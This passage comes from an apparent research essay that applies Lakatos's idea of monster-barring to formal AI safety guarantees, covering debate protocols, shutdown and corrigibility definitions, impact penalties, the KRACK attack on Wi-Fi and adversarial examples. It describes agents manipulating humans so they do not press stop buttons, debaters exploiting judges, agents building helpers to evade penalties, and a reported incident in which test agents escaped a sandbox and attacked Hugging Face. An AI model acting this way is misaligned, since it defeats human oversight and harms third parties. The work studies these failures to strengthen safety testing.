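*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed several of these weaknesses. Alice now states which subclaims are true, and Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those statements. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities given by the same calculation.

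For example, Alice might say that a statistical assumption is justified because 66 of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it, when a majority of 50 would be enough. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be bad, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a bad one by picking at random. If she claims only 50 supporting papers, a single bad one would overturn the majority, and Bob's chance may be as low as 1 in 50. The table shows what happens when all three levels of an argument have this form.

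| Alice's claim at each level | Sensitivity ρ | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed to be 95% sure of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support it, and 50 are needed | 3.9 | 1 in 59 | 174 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it, and 50 are needed | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | 374,000 |
| All 99 papers support it, and 99 are needed | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | 2.9 million |

The sensitivity is the same ρ as before, but Bob calculates it from Alice's answers, so he can check it without knowing the truth. The guarantee now covers each question, not only the average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the earlier proof Bob has to be designed for a particular Alice. But a true claim that really depends on 50 of 99 papers still loses.

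Li and colleagues also proved that this loss is unavoidable within their model. If every level of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the questions at the bottom are all different, no protocol can reliably detect a false conclusion with fewer than roughly ρ^d questions to the human. The condition therefore does not exclude arguments that a better debate protocol of this kind could have handled. By contrast, the conditions that Lakatos's teacher placed on his theorem excluded a star-polyhedron that obeys Euler's formula. But Li and colleagues' proof treats human judgment as a black box, which Bob can learn about only by asking. A critic who understands the subject might know where to look, which was the reason for using a capable AI. Barnes still hopes for a protocol that can recognise when the debaters would be able to find an error if there were one.

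Removing the second debater leads to a similar condition. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi have a single AI prove its answer to the judge interactively. According to Li and colleagues, this works if the computation tolerates errors in a small fraction of the human answers (a special case of low sensitivity) or if human judgment has a certain algebraic structure, which seems unlikely. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies the judge's workload instead. For a function that a circuit of a million gates can compute, the judge needs to read at most 23 bits of the debate. This bound covers only what the judge reads, so it doesn't make a hidden error easier for a debater to find.

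### What happens in training

All these theorems describe the best strategies, which training may not find. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents on prover–estimator games and found that the agents settled into degenerate strategies, which exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed no information. This is evidence against the informal claim that training with these rewards produces honest systems, though it does not contradict the theorem. Li and colleagues argue that their protocol should be easier to train, because a debater's best strategy no longer depends on its opponent's. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls for putting learning at the centre of the theory, since a judge can certify a correct answer without teaching a model to find one.

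Experiments with looser forms of debate have been more encouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained with debate were less likely to exploit flaws in their reward than models trained in the ordinary way with an AI judge. It leaves to future work the problem of debaters who learn to fool the judge, and tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, where debate would be most valuable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found the difference its title describes, so experiments that use a weak model in place of a human judge may underestimate how much debate helps people. None of these results shows how often an honest debater can find a stable argument for a true answer. Earlier experiments had been too small to detect obfuscated arguments, so Irving and his colleagues at the UK AI Security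 Institute were planning datasets to probe them.

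## When ruling out a counterexample is legitimate

Debate's stability condition leaves some true answers outside the guarantee. Most of the other proposals also ended up with a narrower claim than they started with. The table lists one important counterexample from each of the seven cases.

| Proposal | Counterexample | What it struck | Response | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | An agent builds an arm that presses its shutdown button after bad luck | Adequacy claim | Surrender, keeping the proofs | Theorems about some incentives, but no solution to the shutdown problem |
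| Off-switch game | A robot has a sign error in its model of what people want | Assumption that the robot's beliefs are sound | Mostly lemma-incorporation | Deference from an uncertain robot with a sound model and a reliable human |
| Thornley's shutdown theorem | An agent minds defying a request to shut down | Assumption that the agent does not care about tampering for its own sake | None needed, since the theorem states the assumption; the critic proposed a narrower problem | The theorem, and a dispute about how often its assumptions hold |
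| Harms's formula for power | An AI ruins the world whenever people act on their real values | Conclusion that obedience scores highest, and so the adequacy claim | Surrender of the formula | The aim of corrigibility, without a definition |
| Attainable utility preservation | An agent builds a helper that the penalty does not register | Adequacy claim | Redesign, then a concession when a second helper defeated the new version | Good experimental results for agents that cannot build helpers |
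| Eliciting latent knowledge | A reporter says what a human observer would believe | Conclusion that a training strategy works in every case | A new strategy each time, and later a narrower programme | Estimates for random networks, but no strategy for the worst case |
| Debate | A long argument contains an error that neither debater can find | Assumption of unlimited computing power, and so the adequacy claim | Lemma-incorporation | A guarantee for true answers that have stable arguments |

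None of these responses is monster-barring, but that may be due to the choice of cases. In four of them (utility indifference, Harms's formula, latent knowledge and debate), someone who helped write the proposal also helped find the counterexample, and people who publish objections to their own work have little reason to hide that they have narrowed a claim. Even an openly stated restriction can leave a guarantee that covers nothing anyone wants to build.

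### Reasons to leave things out

Every theorem has a scope, and a model that left nothing out would be as hard to understand as the world. Soares and colleagues learned a good deal from a model of an agent that acts only twice. A narrow defence can also be useful in practice. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a spam filter built to cope with deliberately misspelt words. It still made errors in the worst case, but it was useful because spammers were misspelling words. Its designers would have produced nothing if they had insisted on stopping every conceivable message first.

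Lakatos's later work on the natural sciences supports this tolerance. He argued that scientists protect a "hard core" of central claims by revising the auxiliary assumptions around it. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, and Lakatos thought they were right to keep the theory until Einstein offered a better one. Motterlini's *Professor Lakatos Between the Hegelian Devil and the Popperian Deep Blue Sea* connects this to Lakatos's work on polyhedra, where mathematicians also save the core of their research by blaming an auxiliary lemma for a refutation. Lakatos even allowed scientists to put a contradiction into "temporary, ad hoc quarantine" and carry on, as Niels Bohr did with his model of the atom.

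Lakatos thought some rescues were better than others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he called a research programme *progressive* if its new versions predict unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true. A programme is *degenerating* if its revisions predict nothing new, or if its new predictions keep failing. He judged programmes that make no empirical predictions by a different standard. Such a programme degenerates when the only problems it solves are ones it created itself. His example was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how facts could partly confirm scientific theories and, in Lakatos's view, ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

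Thornley's work on neutrality looks progressive by the first standard. The theory predicted that models trained only to randomise between short and long runs would become less willing to make sacrifices for better odds of surviving, and experiments partly confirmed this. The work on impact measures is harder to judge. Each new baseline removed one problem and created another, until some researchers went back to an earlier baseline. This pattern resembles Carnap's urn, but attainable utility preservation also worked in SafeLife's much larger environment.

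Such verdicts can be wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, judged that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. In 1987 James Flynn reported large differences between generations that heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme became the stronger of the two. Researchers can wait for such reversals if nobody depends on the theory in the meantime. Astronomers could look for an explanation of Mercury's orbit without putting anyone at risk, but a developer who deploys a system with a known counterexample in quarantine exposes users to that counterexample.

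### An attack that contradicted no theorem

The history of Wi-Fi security shows how much a correct proof can leave out. In 2017 most Wi-Fi networks used a protocol called WPA2. When a phone joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, usually a router, and both derive the same secret key. They encrypt each packet of data by combining it with a stream of secret numbers determined by the key and a counter.

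A one-digit example shows why the counter must never repeat. Suppose the secret number is 7 and the phone is sending a 5. It adds them and transmits the last digit of 12, which is 2. If it later encrypts another digit with the same key and counter value, it adds 7 again. An eavesdropper who knows the first digit was 5 can work out the 7 and read the second digit.

If the access point does not receive the fourth message, it sends the third one again. The phone then reinstalls the key it is already using and resets the counter to zero. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens realised that an attacker could force this by blocking the fourth message. They named the method a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK.

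The KRACK attack surprised people because WPA2 had seemed secure. Vanhoef noted in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) that for over a decade nobody had found an attack on the handshake apart from guessing passwords. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues had proved that the handshake's four messages produce a secret key even if an attacker tampers with them. Other researchers had proved that the encryption is secure as long as no counter value repeats. KRACK makes counter values repeat without revealing the key, so it contradicts neither result. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that people had studied the two parts separately, and that apparently nobody had looked closely at how they fitted together.

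KRACK therefore resembles both objections to the hospital delivery robot. Like the wet floor, it violates an assumption, here the one behind the encryption proofs. It also resembles the blocked fire door because it satisfies everything in the other theorem but refutes the adequacy claim that a secret key makes the connection safe.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identifies three simplifications in the 2005 model, each of which was enough to hide the KRACK attack. The model left out the properties of the encryption. It tracked only one of the counters and assumed it never decreased. It also treated each exchange as a fixed sequence of messages, without the branches in which a counter can reset. Nobody had thought of KRACK in 2005, so the researchers had not ruled it out as a special case.

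The first repairs were piecemeal. Vanhoef and Piessens suggested countermeasures in 2017, and the IEEE, the standards body, adopted a slightly different one. A year later they bypassed both with new variants of the attack, including one that used a power-saving mode. The repairs had the same problem as those of Lakatos's Beta, whose list of exceptions was never complete.

Cremers and colleagues then built a model that included the missing parts. They assumed that an attacker who sees a counter value repeat learns the key, which is worse than what happens in a real KRACK attack. The model reproduced the known attacks on the unpatched protocol. They proved that with two patches, the keys stay secret and the phone and the access point can each be sure who the other is. The patches stop a device from resetting the counter of a key in use and make it delete the network's shared group key before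 going to sleep. Because they did not tailor the model to the known attacks, the proof covers a much larger class of attacks, which makes this a progressive change in Lakatos's sense.

*Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties* showed that a model vulnerable to the KRACK attack can satisfy every security property the Wi-Fi standard requires of the handshake. It therefore proposed adding a property to the definition rather than ruling out the counterexample.

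### Changing a few pixels

Researchers in image recognition deliberately ruled out some counterexamples. A neural network that correctly labels a picture may mislabel it after changes that a person cannot see. By 2018, most work on defences against this let the attacker alter a random picture, but only if the size of the alteration stayed below a limit ε. One common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel.

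The rules originally made sense because a small enough change to a picture of a cat cannot turn it into a picture of a dog, so researchers know the correct label without asking anyone. Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues, who helped establish this test, meant it as a toy problem and hoped its solutions would also work elsewhere.

Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, argued that this hope had failed. They counted well over fifty papers that followed the rules, many of which presented their results as security improvements. Yet they could not find a compelling case of a real attacker who had to make invisible changes. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to fool a copyright filter, because viewers will tolerate the cropping.

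They also tested a leading defence for recognising handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks that stayed within its limit. When they altered the background and left the digit legible, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle caused an error after a median of six attempts. Many defences also increased the number of mistakes on unaltered pictures, which helps an attacker who changes nothing and waits for an error. The narrow scope had not made the results reliable either, since other researchers had shown that, even under the standard rules, 18 defences were weaker than reported.

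Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers who kept studying small changes to either describe a realistic attacker or present the work as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security. Goodfellow added that basic research on small changes might still benefit security later.

### Six tests

These histories suggest six questions to ask about an exclusion:

1. *Did the researchers announce it as a change?* The teacher in Lakatos's dialogue refuses to alter his position under cover of "I meant". Readers who do not know that a claim has changed cannot judge whether they still want it.
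2. *Can they state it without mentioning the counterexample or the conclusion they want?* The philosopher Gregory Currie describes lemma-incorporation as replacing "every P is Q" with "every P′ is Q", where P′ combines the premises of the proof. The new condition comes from the argument and not from Q. Definition P fails this test, as does defining a "clear" shutdown order as one that models obey.
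3. *Can someone check that the condition holds where the system will be used?* An engineer can test Holtman's requirement that tampering with the button leave the agent worse off. Nobody can inspect the true utility function in Carey and Everitt's conditions.
4. *Did the advertised claim shrink to match?* Nayebi's did, for the most part, when he stopped calling his framework implementable. Much of the work that Gilmer and colleagues criticised promised security that its rules could not support.
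5. *Does the same mechanism recur inside the remaining scope?* *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes a list of stages in which mathematicians, having found a hidden lemma, look for it in the proofs of other theorems. The second helper and the 2018 variants of KRACK show why this is worth doing.
6. *Would the agent, or anyone else, gain by bringing the excluded case about?* Lakatos had no need for this question. It comes from the argument of Soares and colleagues that a capable agent will search for gaps in any list of penalties.

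An exclusion can pass several of these tests and still be badly chosen. Beta's rule against tunnels is open, easy to check and independent of Euler's formula, but it excludes a solid that obeys the formula. A cube with a square hole drilled straight through it, which turns two of its faces into flat rings, has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. This fault is less serious in a safety guarantee, where it is safer to claim too little than too much.

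### Exceptions that somebody wants

A rare case excluded from a safety guarantee may become more common if someone benefits from causing it, whereas a rare polyhedron excluded from Euler's formula stays as rare as before.

KRACK is an example. The last message of a handshake sometimes gets lost through ordinary radio noise, and a phone may then reinstall its key even without an attack. An attacker can cause this on demand by blocking the message. An engineer who estimated the danger only from how often it happens by accident might reasonably have ignored it.

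With an optimising agent, no outside attacker is necessary. Suppose a robot has a million possible plans. One of them exploits a gap in its impact penalty and scores 10, while the others score at most 9. If the robot picked a plan at random, it would exploit the gap once in a million times. If it instead examines n random plans and carries out the best, the probability that it exploits the gap is

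1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

This is about 0.1% when n is 1,000, 63% when n is a million and 99.3% when n is five million. The figure rises because the robot has become better at searching, while the gap has stayed the same size. An exclusion that is harmless for a weak agent can therefore become dangerous when developers replace that agent with a more capable one, even if they change nothing else.

Goodfellow made a similar point in disagreeing with his own co-authors, who had argued that a classifier that makes mistakes over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. He replied that the volume is usually irrelevant. One standard attack shifts every pixel up or down by the same small amount, whichever increases the classifier's error. This yields one altered picture for each original, so the set of altered pictures has zero volume and a random change would practically never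 land in it. But the attacker can calculate the altered picture directly, and it fools most undefended classifiers.

He proposed judging a defence by how often attackers are likely to appear. In one comparison, a defended classifier was better than an undefended one only if attackers using a specified method were present at least 7.1% of the time. This calculation suits a threat whose frequency does not depend on the design, but not an agent that benefits from the exception, because the agent's choices then determine the frequency.

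The benefit can also arise in training, which rewards the human simulator for repeating its labellers' mistakes even if it plans nothing. The sixth test therefore applies even to a system that does not pursue its reward as a goal, if training selects for behaviour that exploits the gap.

The test readmits a monster only if the agent would gain a specific benefit from it and has a feasible way to get that benefit. This requirement answers the objection that the test would readmit every monster, and so halt research, because a sufficiently capable agent could exploit almost anything. The hospital robot gains nothing from an earthquake and cannot cause one, so its designer can leave earthquakes out and treat them as an ordinary risk. The designer can usually treat wet floors the same way. But if the robot is carrying drinks and sliding would get it to the ward sooner, it has a reason to spill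 them, and the designer can no longer rely on how often the floor is normally wet.

The test also explains why an impact guarantee for a vacuum cleaner can leave out helpers, while a guarantee for a powerful agent must cover them, because a powerful agent would gain by building a helper.

### Two borderline cases

The tests can give different results for the same exclusion. After KRACK, other researchers found a flaw called Kr00k, in which some Wi-Fi chips kept encrypting and sending data after the device left the network. Cremers and colleagues excluded it because the fault was in the chips, not in the standard they had analysed. The table compares this exclusion with the exclusion of unstable arguments from the guarantee for debate.

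| Test | Kr00k and the WPA2 proof | Unstable arguments and debate |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers announce it? | Yes | Yes |
| Can they state it independently? | Yes: devices must follow the standard | Yes: errors must not grow beyond a limit |
| Can someone check it in use? | Only by examining each type of chip | Not directly in the 2025 protocol, but yes in the 2026 one |
| Does the advertised claim match? | Yes, it concerns the protocol's design | Barnes found the 2025 title misleading |
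| Does the mechanism recur within the scope? | Not in devices that follow the standard | Not if the arguments are really stable |
| Would anyone gain by bringing it about? | Yes, an attacker can look for faulty chips | A debater defending a false claim gains almost nothing |

The exclusion of Kr00k does well on candour but badly on the last test. It is fair in a paper about protocol design, since no design can prevent a manufacturer from ignoring it, but it would be unfair in a promise to a phone's owner, who cannot inspect the chip and can be attacked through the flaw whichever document it violates.

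Even the line between design and implementation is less clear than it looks. According to Green, the standard did not formally describe the handshake, so manufacturers had to work from scattered pseudocode that led to the vulnerable behaviour. Some Linux and Android devices did worse and installed an all-zero key, apparently because their programmers had followed a remark in the standard about clearing the key from memory. Dismissing KRACK as an implementation error would therefore have been wrong. Cremers and colleagues have a better case for dismissing Kr00k on those grounds, because the affected chips did something the standard did not provide for.

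The stability condition shows the opposite pattern. Barnes objects to how its designers described the result, and a more modest title would resolve that objection. The result on the last test is reassuring because the exclusion loses some true answers but does not admit false ones.

That reassurance depends on how people interpret the verdict. Suppose a debater correctly argues that a chemical plant is unsafe, but loses because the evidence is fragile. The plant's owners will look for other evidence if they treat the loss as "no answer". But if they treat it as proof that the plant is safe, anyone who wants the plant to stay open could exploit the excluded case by choosing to debate the questions whose true answers are hardest to defend.

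## How to test a formal safety definition

People can judge whether it is fair to exclude a counterexample only after somebody has found it. Harms's experience suggests that a designer should not rely on curious readers to find one. A serious test has six steps, each of them already common practice somewhere in mathematics, cryptography or software verification:

1. Record the model, definition, theorem, scope and adequacy claim.
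2. Run the definition against a fixed set of known failures.
3. Have a computer search every small model.
4. Remove the theorem's assumptions to see which ones it needs.
5. Log every change to the definition or the claim.
6. Give the result to independent breakers who have a reason to succeed.

### The record

A simple, invented definition of shutdown can illustrate these steps. It applies to an AI agent that runs on a company's server and has a stop button.

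- **Model.** The agent is running or off, and the button is up or down, which gives four states. The agent starts out running with the button up. At each step the system moves to one of the states that its design allows.
- **Definition.** An agent is *stoppable* if it is off one step after any state in which the button is down.
- **Theorem.** Once the button has gone down, a stoppable agent is off at every later step. The designer assumes a *latch* (a button that goes down stays down) and *no restart* (an agent that is off stays off).
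- **Scope.** One agent on one server.
- **Adequacy claim.** With this button, people decide when the agent's work stops.

If a designer writes this down first, any later change to the meaning of a term will leave a trace. The software project behind *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) also stores a digital fingerprint of the manuscript, which would reveal any later edit, and lists each obligation that nobody has yet checked by computer.

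Mathematicians have benefited from fixing a statement in advance. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written for Lean, a proof assistant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps, that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable 5. A formal proof then confirmed it against a statement already in the collection, so nobody could suspect him of changing the statement to fit his counterexample.

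### Known failures

Old counterexamples are easy to reuse. Carey and Everitt reproduce two in an appendix. In one, a human is equally likely to want a shutdown or not, and she asks for one exactly when she wants it, unless the agent manipulates her. Agents that use utility indifference or causal indifference choose to manipulate her. She then sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown when she wants one, and her expected utility is −0.25, which is no better than a shutdown.

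The other example shows how an agent that tries to learn what the human wants can fail. She has one of three preferences, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and manipulation shifts her report by one place. Manipulating her brings a small benefit, so the agent does it and corrects her answer for the shift. If it is wrong about how manipulation affects her, it misreads every answer and her expected utility is −2/3. Her expected utility would have been 2/3 with an agent that left her alone and did as she asked.

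Running this second example requires correcting a slip. The text describes an alternative human who reports accurately even when manipulated, but the reply given as optimal for her is optimal only if manipulation shifts her report by two places. A shared set of test cases would be more reliable if it were written as working code.

The table applies these cases and two from the 2015 corrigibility paper to the stop button. The three-preference case becomes an agent that tricks people into pressing the button when they want the agent to continue, and then ignores the press.

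| Known failure | Can a stoppable agent do this? | Does it refute the adequacy claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulates people into not pressing | Yes | Yes |
| Distorts people's requests, then reinterprets them | No, because it keeps running after a press | No |
| Leaves machinery or other programs running after it stops | Yes | Yes |
| Builds an arm that presses the button after bad luck | Yes | Yes |

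Carey and Everitt's work also shows how to construct new cases. To prove that people need an obedient agent, they take any agent that might ignore a request and alter the human's values so that being ignored in that situation harms her enough that she would have been better off with a shutdown. A tester can do the same with any gap in a definition, even one that seems to matter only rarely.

### Every small machine

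A computer can examine every possible system with four states. Each state can lead to any one or more of the four, which gives 15 possibilities per state and 15⁴ = 50,625 systems. The table shows the results of a search using the definition alone, without the latch or the no-restart assumption.

| Machines | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 50,625 |
| Stoppable | 8,481 |
| Stoppable, but the button can never go down | 4,725 |
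| Stoppable, but the agent can run again after a press | 2,104 |
| Stoppable, with a button that can go down and an agent that then stays off | 1,652 |

More than half of the stoppable machines qualify only because nobody can press the button. They satisfy the definition vacuously, as the cylinder satisfied the condition about diagonals. The designer can exclude them by also requiring that somebody be able to press the button whenever the agent is running. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on self-improving coding agents, guards against empty conditions by supplying "non-vacuity witnesses", which are examples that meet the conditions.

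The 2,104 other failures involve a restart. In a typical one, the button goes down, the agent switches off, the button springs back up and the agent starts again. These numbers count designs and are not probabilities, since engineers don't choose designs at random. But a single machine is enough to expose a fault, and the search will find any such machine that fits into four states.

The same method would have revealed the flaw in Harms's formula. With two value systems and three outcomes, one of them ruinous under both systems, an AI has only 81 possible policies. A computer would quickly have found that a ruinous policy scores highest.

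But the number of machines grows very quickly. Suppose the designer adds one more yes-or-no fact to the model, whether any program that the agent started is still running. There are now eight states and 255⁸ machines, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than 500 years. Tools such as Daniel Jackson's Alloy avoid listing them all by translating the definition and the suspected failure into one logical formula and using a solver to search for a machine that satisfies both.

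Jackson's approach assumes that most errors show up in small examples. This is often true but not guaranteed. For example, one suggested repair to Harms's formula worked with two value systems but failed with three.

### Removing assumptions

The stop-button theorem has two assumptions besides the definition, the latch and the no-restart rule. If the designer drops only one of them, the search finds no counterexample. The no-restart rule is enough because an agent that has stopped never starts again. The latch is enough because the button stays down and the definition then forces the agent to remain off. The 2,104 failures appear only when the designer drops both.

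Removing assumptions one at a time would therefore have suggested that the theorem needs neither, so a tester has to try removing them together as well. The designer can then keep whichever assumption is easier to guarantee. Here that is probably the latch, since an engineer can build it as a mechanical part. An assumption that the theorem doesn't need, whichever others are removed, may be harmless, but it can also show that the proof leaves out something important, as Nayebi's leaves out the penalty for interfering with the switch.

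When a theorem is too informal for a computer search, one can still drop each assumption in turn and ask what happens. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) sketches a proof for an AI whose goal is to press its own shutdown button, which it can reach only by breaking out of a sandbox. As developers build more capable versions, one should escape and press the button, which would warn them to stop. The paper pairs each assumption with a worry that could be developed into a detailed counterexample: the developers may fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, capabilities may jump too far between versions, the AI may not press the button immediately, or people may carry on after the warning.

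### The log

Every repair changes either the definition or what the designer can claim for it, and a log keeps these changes visible. Thorstad does this in prose when he restates the shutdown problem. For the stop button, the log might look like this:

| Case | Change | What remains of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can press the button | The definition requires that somebody can press it whenever the agent runs | Unchanged |
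| The agent runs again after a press | The latch becomes a stated condition | Only for systems with a latch |
| Other programs keep running | The definition covers everything the agent started | Only where engineers can trace what it started |
| The agent influences whether the button goes down | None | "A press stops the agent's work", not "people decide when it stops" |

The last row is a serious loss because the agent may gain by influencing the button. Under the sixth test of a fair exclusion, the designer cannot dismiss such cases as rare. Ensuring that people know when to press the button would bring the definition close to shutdown instructability, and it would then also depend on the human's true utility function. A designer unwilling to do that can keep the weaker claim, which is still useful to someone who has already decided to press.

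### Real and spurious counterexamples

A counterexample in a simplified model may be impossible in the real system. Ignoring it can look like monster-barring, so the designer needs a way to show that the real system excludes it. In 2000 Edmund Clarke and colleagues published a mechanical method for doing this, *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*. Engineers have used it to check hardware designs, and Microsoft later used a version to check Windows device drivers.

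Suppose the server has a watchdog, a program that restarts the agent after a crash. The real system has four states: running, stopping, stopped and crashed. A running agent moves to "stopping" if somebody presses the button, and it can also crash. From "stopping" it moves to "stopped" and remains there. From "crashed" it returns to "running". The method then works as follows:

1. **Simplify.** Put real states into groups. Here, "stopped" and "crashed" form a group called "off". The simplified model allows a move between two groups if any state in one can lead to any state in the other, so it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more.
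2. **Check.** Search the simplified model for a violation. If there is none, the real system has none either, and the work is finished. In this case the search finds one: running, stopping, off, running.
3. **Replay.** Follow the same path in the real system, keeping track of every state it could be in at each step. After "stopping", it can only be in "stopped", which does not lead back to "running". The path breaks, so the counterexample is spurious.
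4. **Refine.** Split the group where the path broke, so that "stopped" and "crashed" become separate, and return to step 2. The search now finds no violation.

Now suppose the agent can also crash while saving its work after a press. In the replay, the agent reaches "crashed" and the watchdog restarts it, so the counterexample is real. In both versions, whether the case counts depends on how the system behaves, and the claim stays the same. If the real system has finitely many states, the process must end, because each refinement splits at least one group.

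The guarantee holds only if the simplified model allows everything the real system can do. Many models in alignment leave some of that behaviour out. An agent modelled as acting only twice, for example, cannot do anything that takes three steps. The 2005 model of WPA2 also left out behaviour. Finding no violation in such a model is weak evidence about the real system.

Learned systems also make the replay step harder, because it requires an exact description of the real system. Developers have a neural network's weights, but no comparable description of the people and software around it. Even for the network alone, tracking every possible internal state is infeasible at the size of current language models, so testers run trials instead, which can easily miss a rare failure. Failing to reproduce a counterexample therefore doesn't show that it is spurious. Choosing the groups is also hard,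 because nobody knows which internal states of a network correspond to a description such as "plans to restart". The method is still useful for the ordinary software around a model, including its stop button.

### What a checked proof certifies

A proof assistant can remove almost all doubt about the reasoning in a proof. *AIProver* (2026), a paper on translating ordinary proofs into Lean, explains that Lean can confirm a proof is valid and has no gaps, but a person has to judge whether the formal statement has the intended meaning, without extra assumptions or missing conditions.

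Lean would accept a proof of the stop-button theorem as the designer first wrote it, but that would not make the adequacy claim any less doubtful. The theorem holds even for the 4,725 machines whose buttons never go down, and the proof doesn't cover programs running on other computers.

Translation errors are common even when a statement's meaning is fairly clear. Contributors to the collection described in *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 unfaithful statements, even though reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution. A later audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were harmless variations, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Terms such as "manipulation" are much vaguer than terms in number theory, so the error rate for safety definitions is probably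 no lower.

The contributors test new definitions by adding simple statements that ought to follow from them. The collection contains 2,144 such tests. Automated provers, including Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, also try to prove and disprove statements throughout the collection. Their successes have mostly exposed errors in the formal statements, so a surprising proof is a reason to reread the definition. The designer of the stop button could add the test "no agent is stoppable if nobody can press its button", which a prover would refute immediately.

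*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) lists four things that a proof of a program's safety assumes: the proof checker works, the underlying mathematical theory is consistent, the definitions capture what people mean by safety, and the model matches the deployed system. The first assumption can fail. In 2026, the developers of the proof checker Lean fixed several bugs, found with the help of AI, that let it accept invalid proofs. An OpenAI agent had turned one of these bugs into two separate ways of proving a contradiction.

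Kang and Kim's example of a mismatched model is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents in an isolated environment with one limited connection to the internet, a registry for downloading software packages. The agents escaped through the registry, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment, but they say it treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, when the registry could also be made to send requests to other servers. A proof that modeled the registry the same way could have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

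Nobody seems to have published a definition of corrigibility or shutdown in Lean. One obstacle is the lack of groundwork. According to lunatic at large, in *lunatic at large's shortform*, Lean's main library contains almost no game theory. The alignment theory that researchers have formalised concerns neighbouring subjects:

- *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, proves the correctness of the main protocol in which a debater writes out every step. It leaves out the memory requirements and counts only the questions put to the judge. The judge is an oracle, a source of answers whose reliability the proof does not examine.
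- *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and presents it as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment. But the theorem applies to any agent with consistent preferences, including one whose preferences are terrible for people.
- *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a model of human oversight, has 17 theorems about ordering that Lean has checked. Its results about thresholds and timing remain unchecked.

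*Audit the Scaffold* most clearly separates what it proves from what it assumes. Lean has checked its main results, and where a result depends on a statistical claim, the paper states that claim as a labeled hypothesis, so readers can see which claims still need evidence.

### Why strong breakers matter

Research on image classifiers shows that testing a defence with a weak attack can be misleading. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences, due to appear at a leading machine learning conference, that were supposed to withstand an attacker who knew exactly how they worked. Seven relied on what they called *obfuscated gradients*. An attacker normally calculates how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error. These defences made that calculation fail, for instance by adding randomness or a step with no usable slope, but pictures that could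 fool the classifier still existed. The researchers replaced such steps with a smooth approximation or averaged over the randomness, and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

The designers of those defences had seen attacks fail and concluded that their classifiers were robust. Researchers then learned to tailor attacks to each defence, but in 2020 Florian Tramèr and three colleagues defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried such attacks. Tramèr's group chose the thirteen as instructive examples, so the result does not mean that every defence fails. The 2018 finding of seven out of nine is a better guide to how often published defences relied on this fault, because that study covered all the conference's defences of one type.

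Designers can find faults in their own work, as Soares and colleagues did, but they tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they built it. Outsiders may try others, but they need a reason to spend weeks on somebody else's definition. Cryptographers can make their names by breaking a well-known scheme, and standards bodies encourage them with public competitions. A safety researcher could offer a prize for any case that satisfies the recorded definition but refutes the recorded adequacy claim. The record would make it harder for the judges to reject a winning entry by changing the definition or the claim afterwards.

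### An AI breaker

In 2026 an AI model succeeded where years of expert review had not. HAWK is a digital signature system that lets a recipient check who sent a message, and it was designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. In May, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed it as one of the remaining candidates for a US standard.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a faster attack on HAWK. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on organising the project. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor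 of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended.

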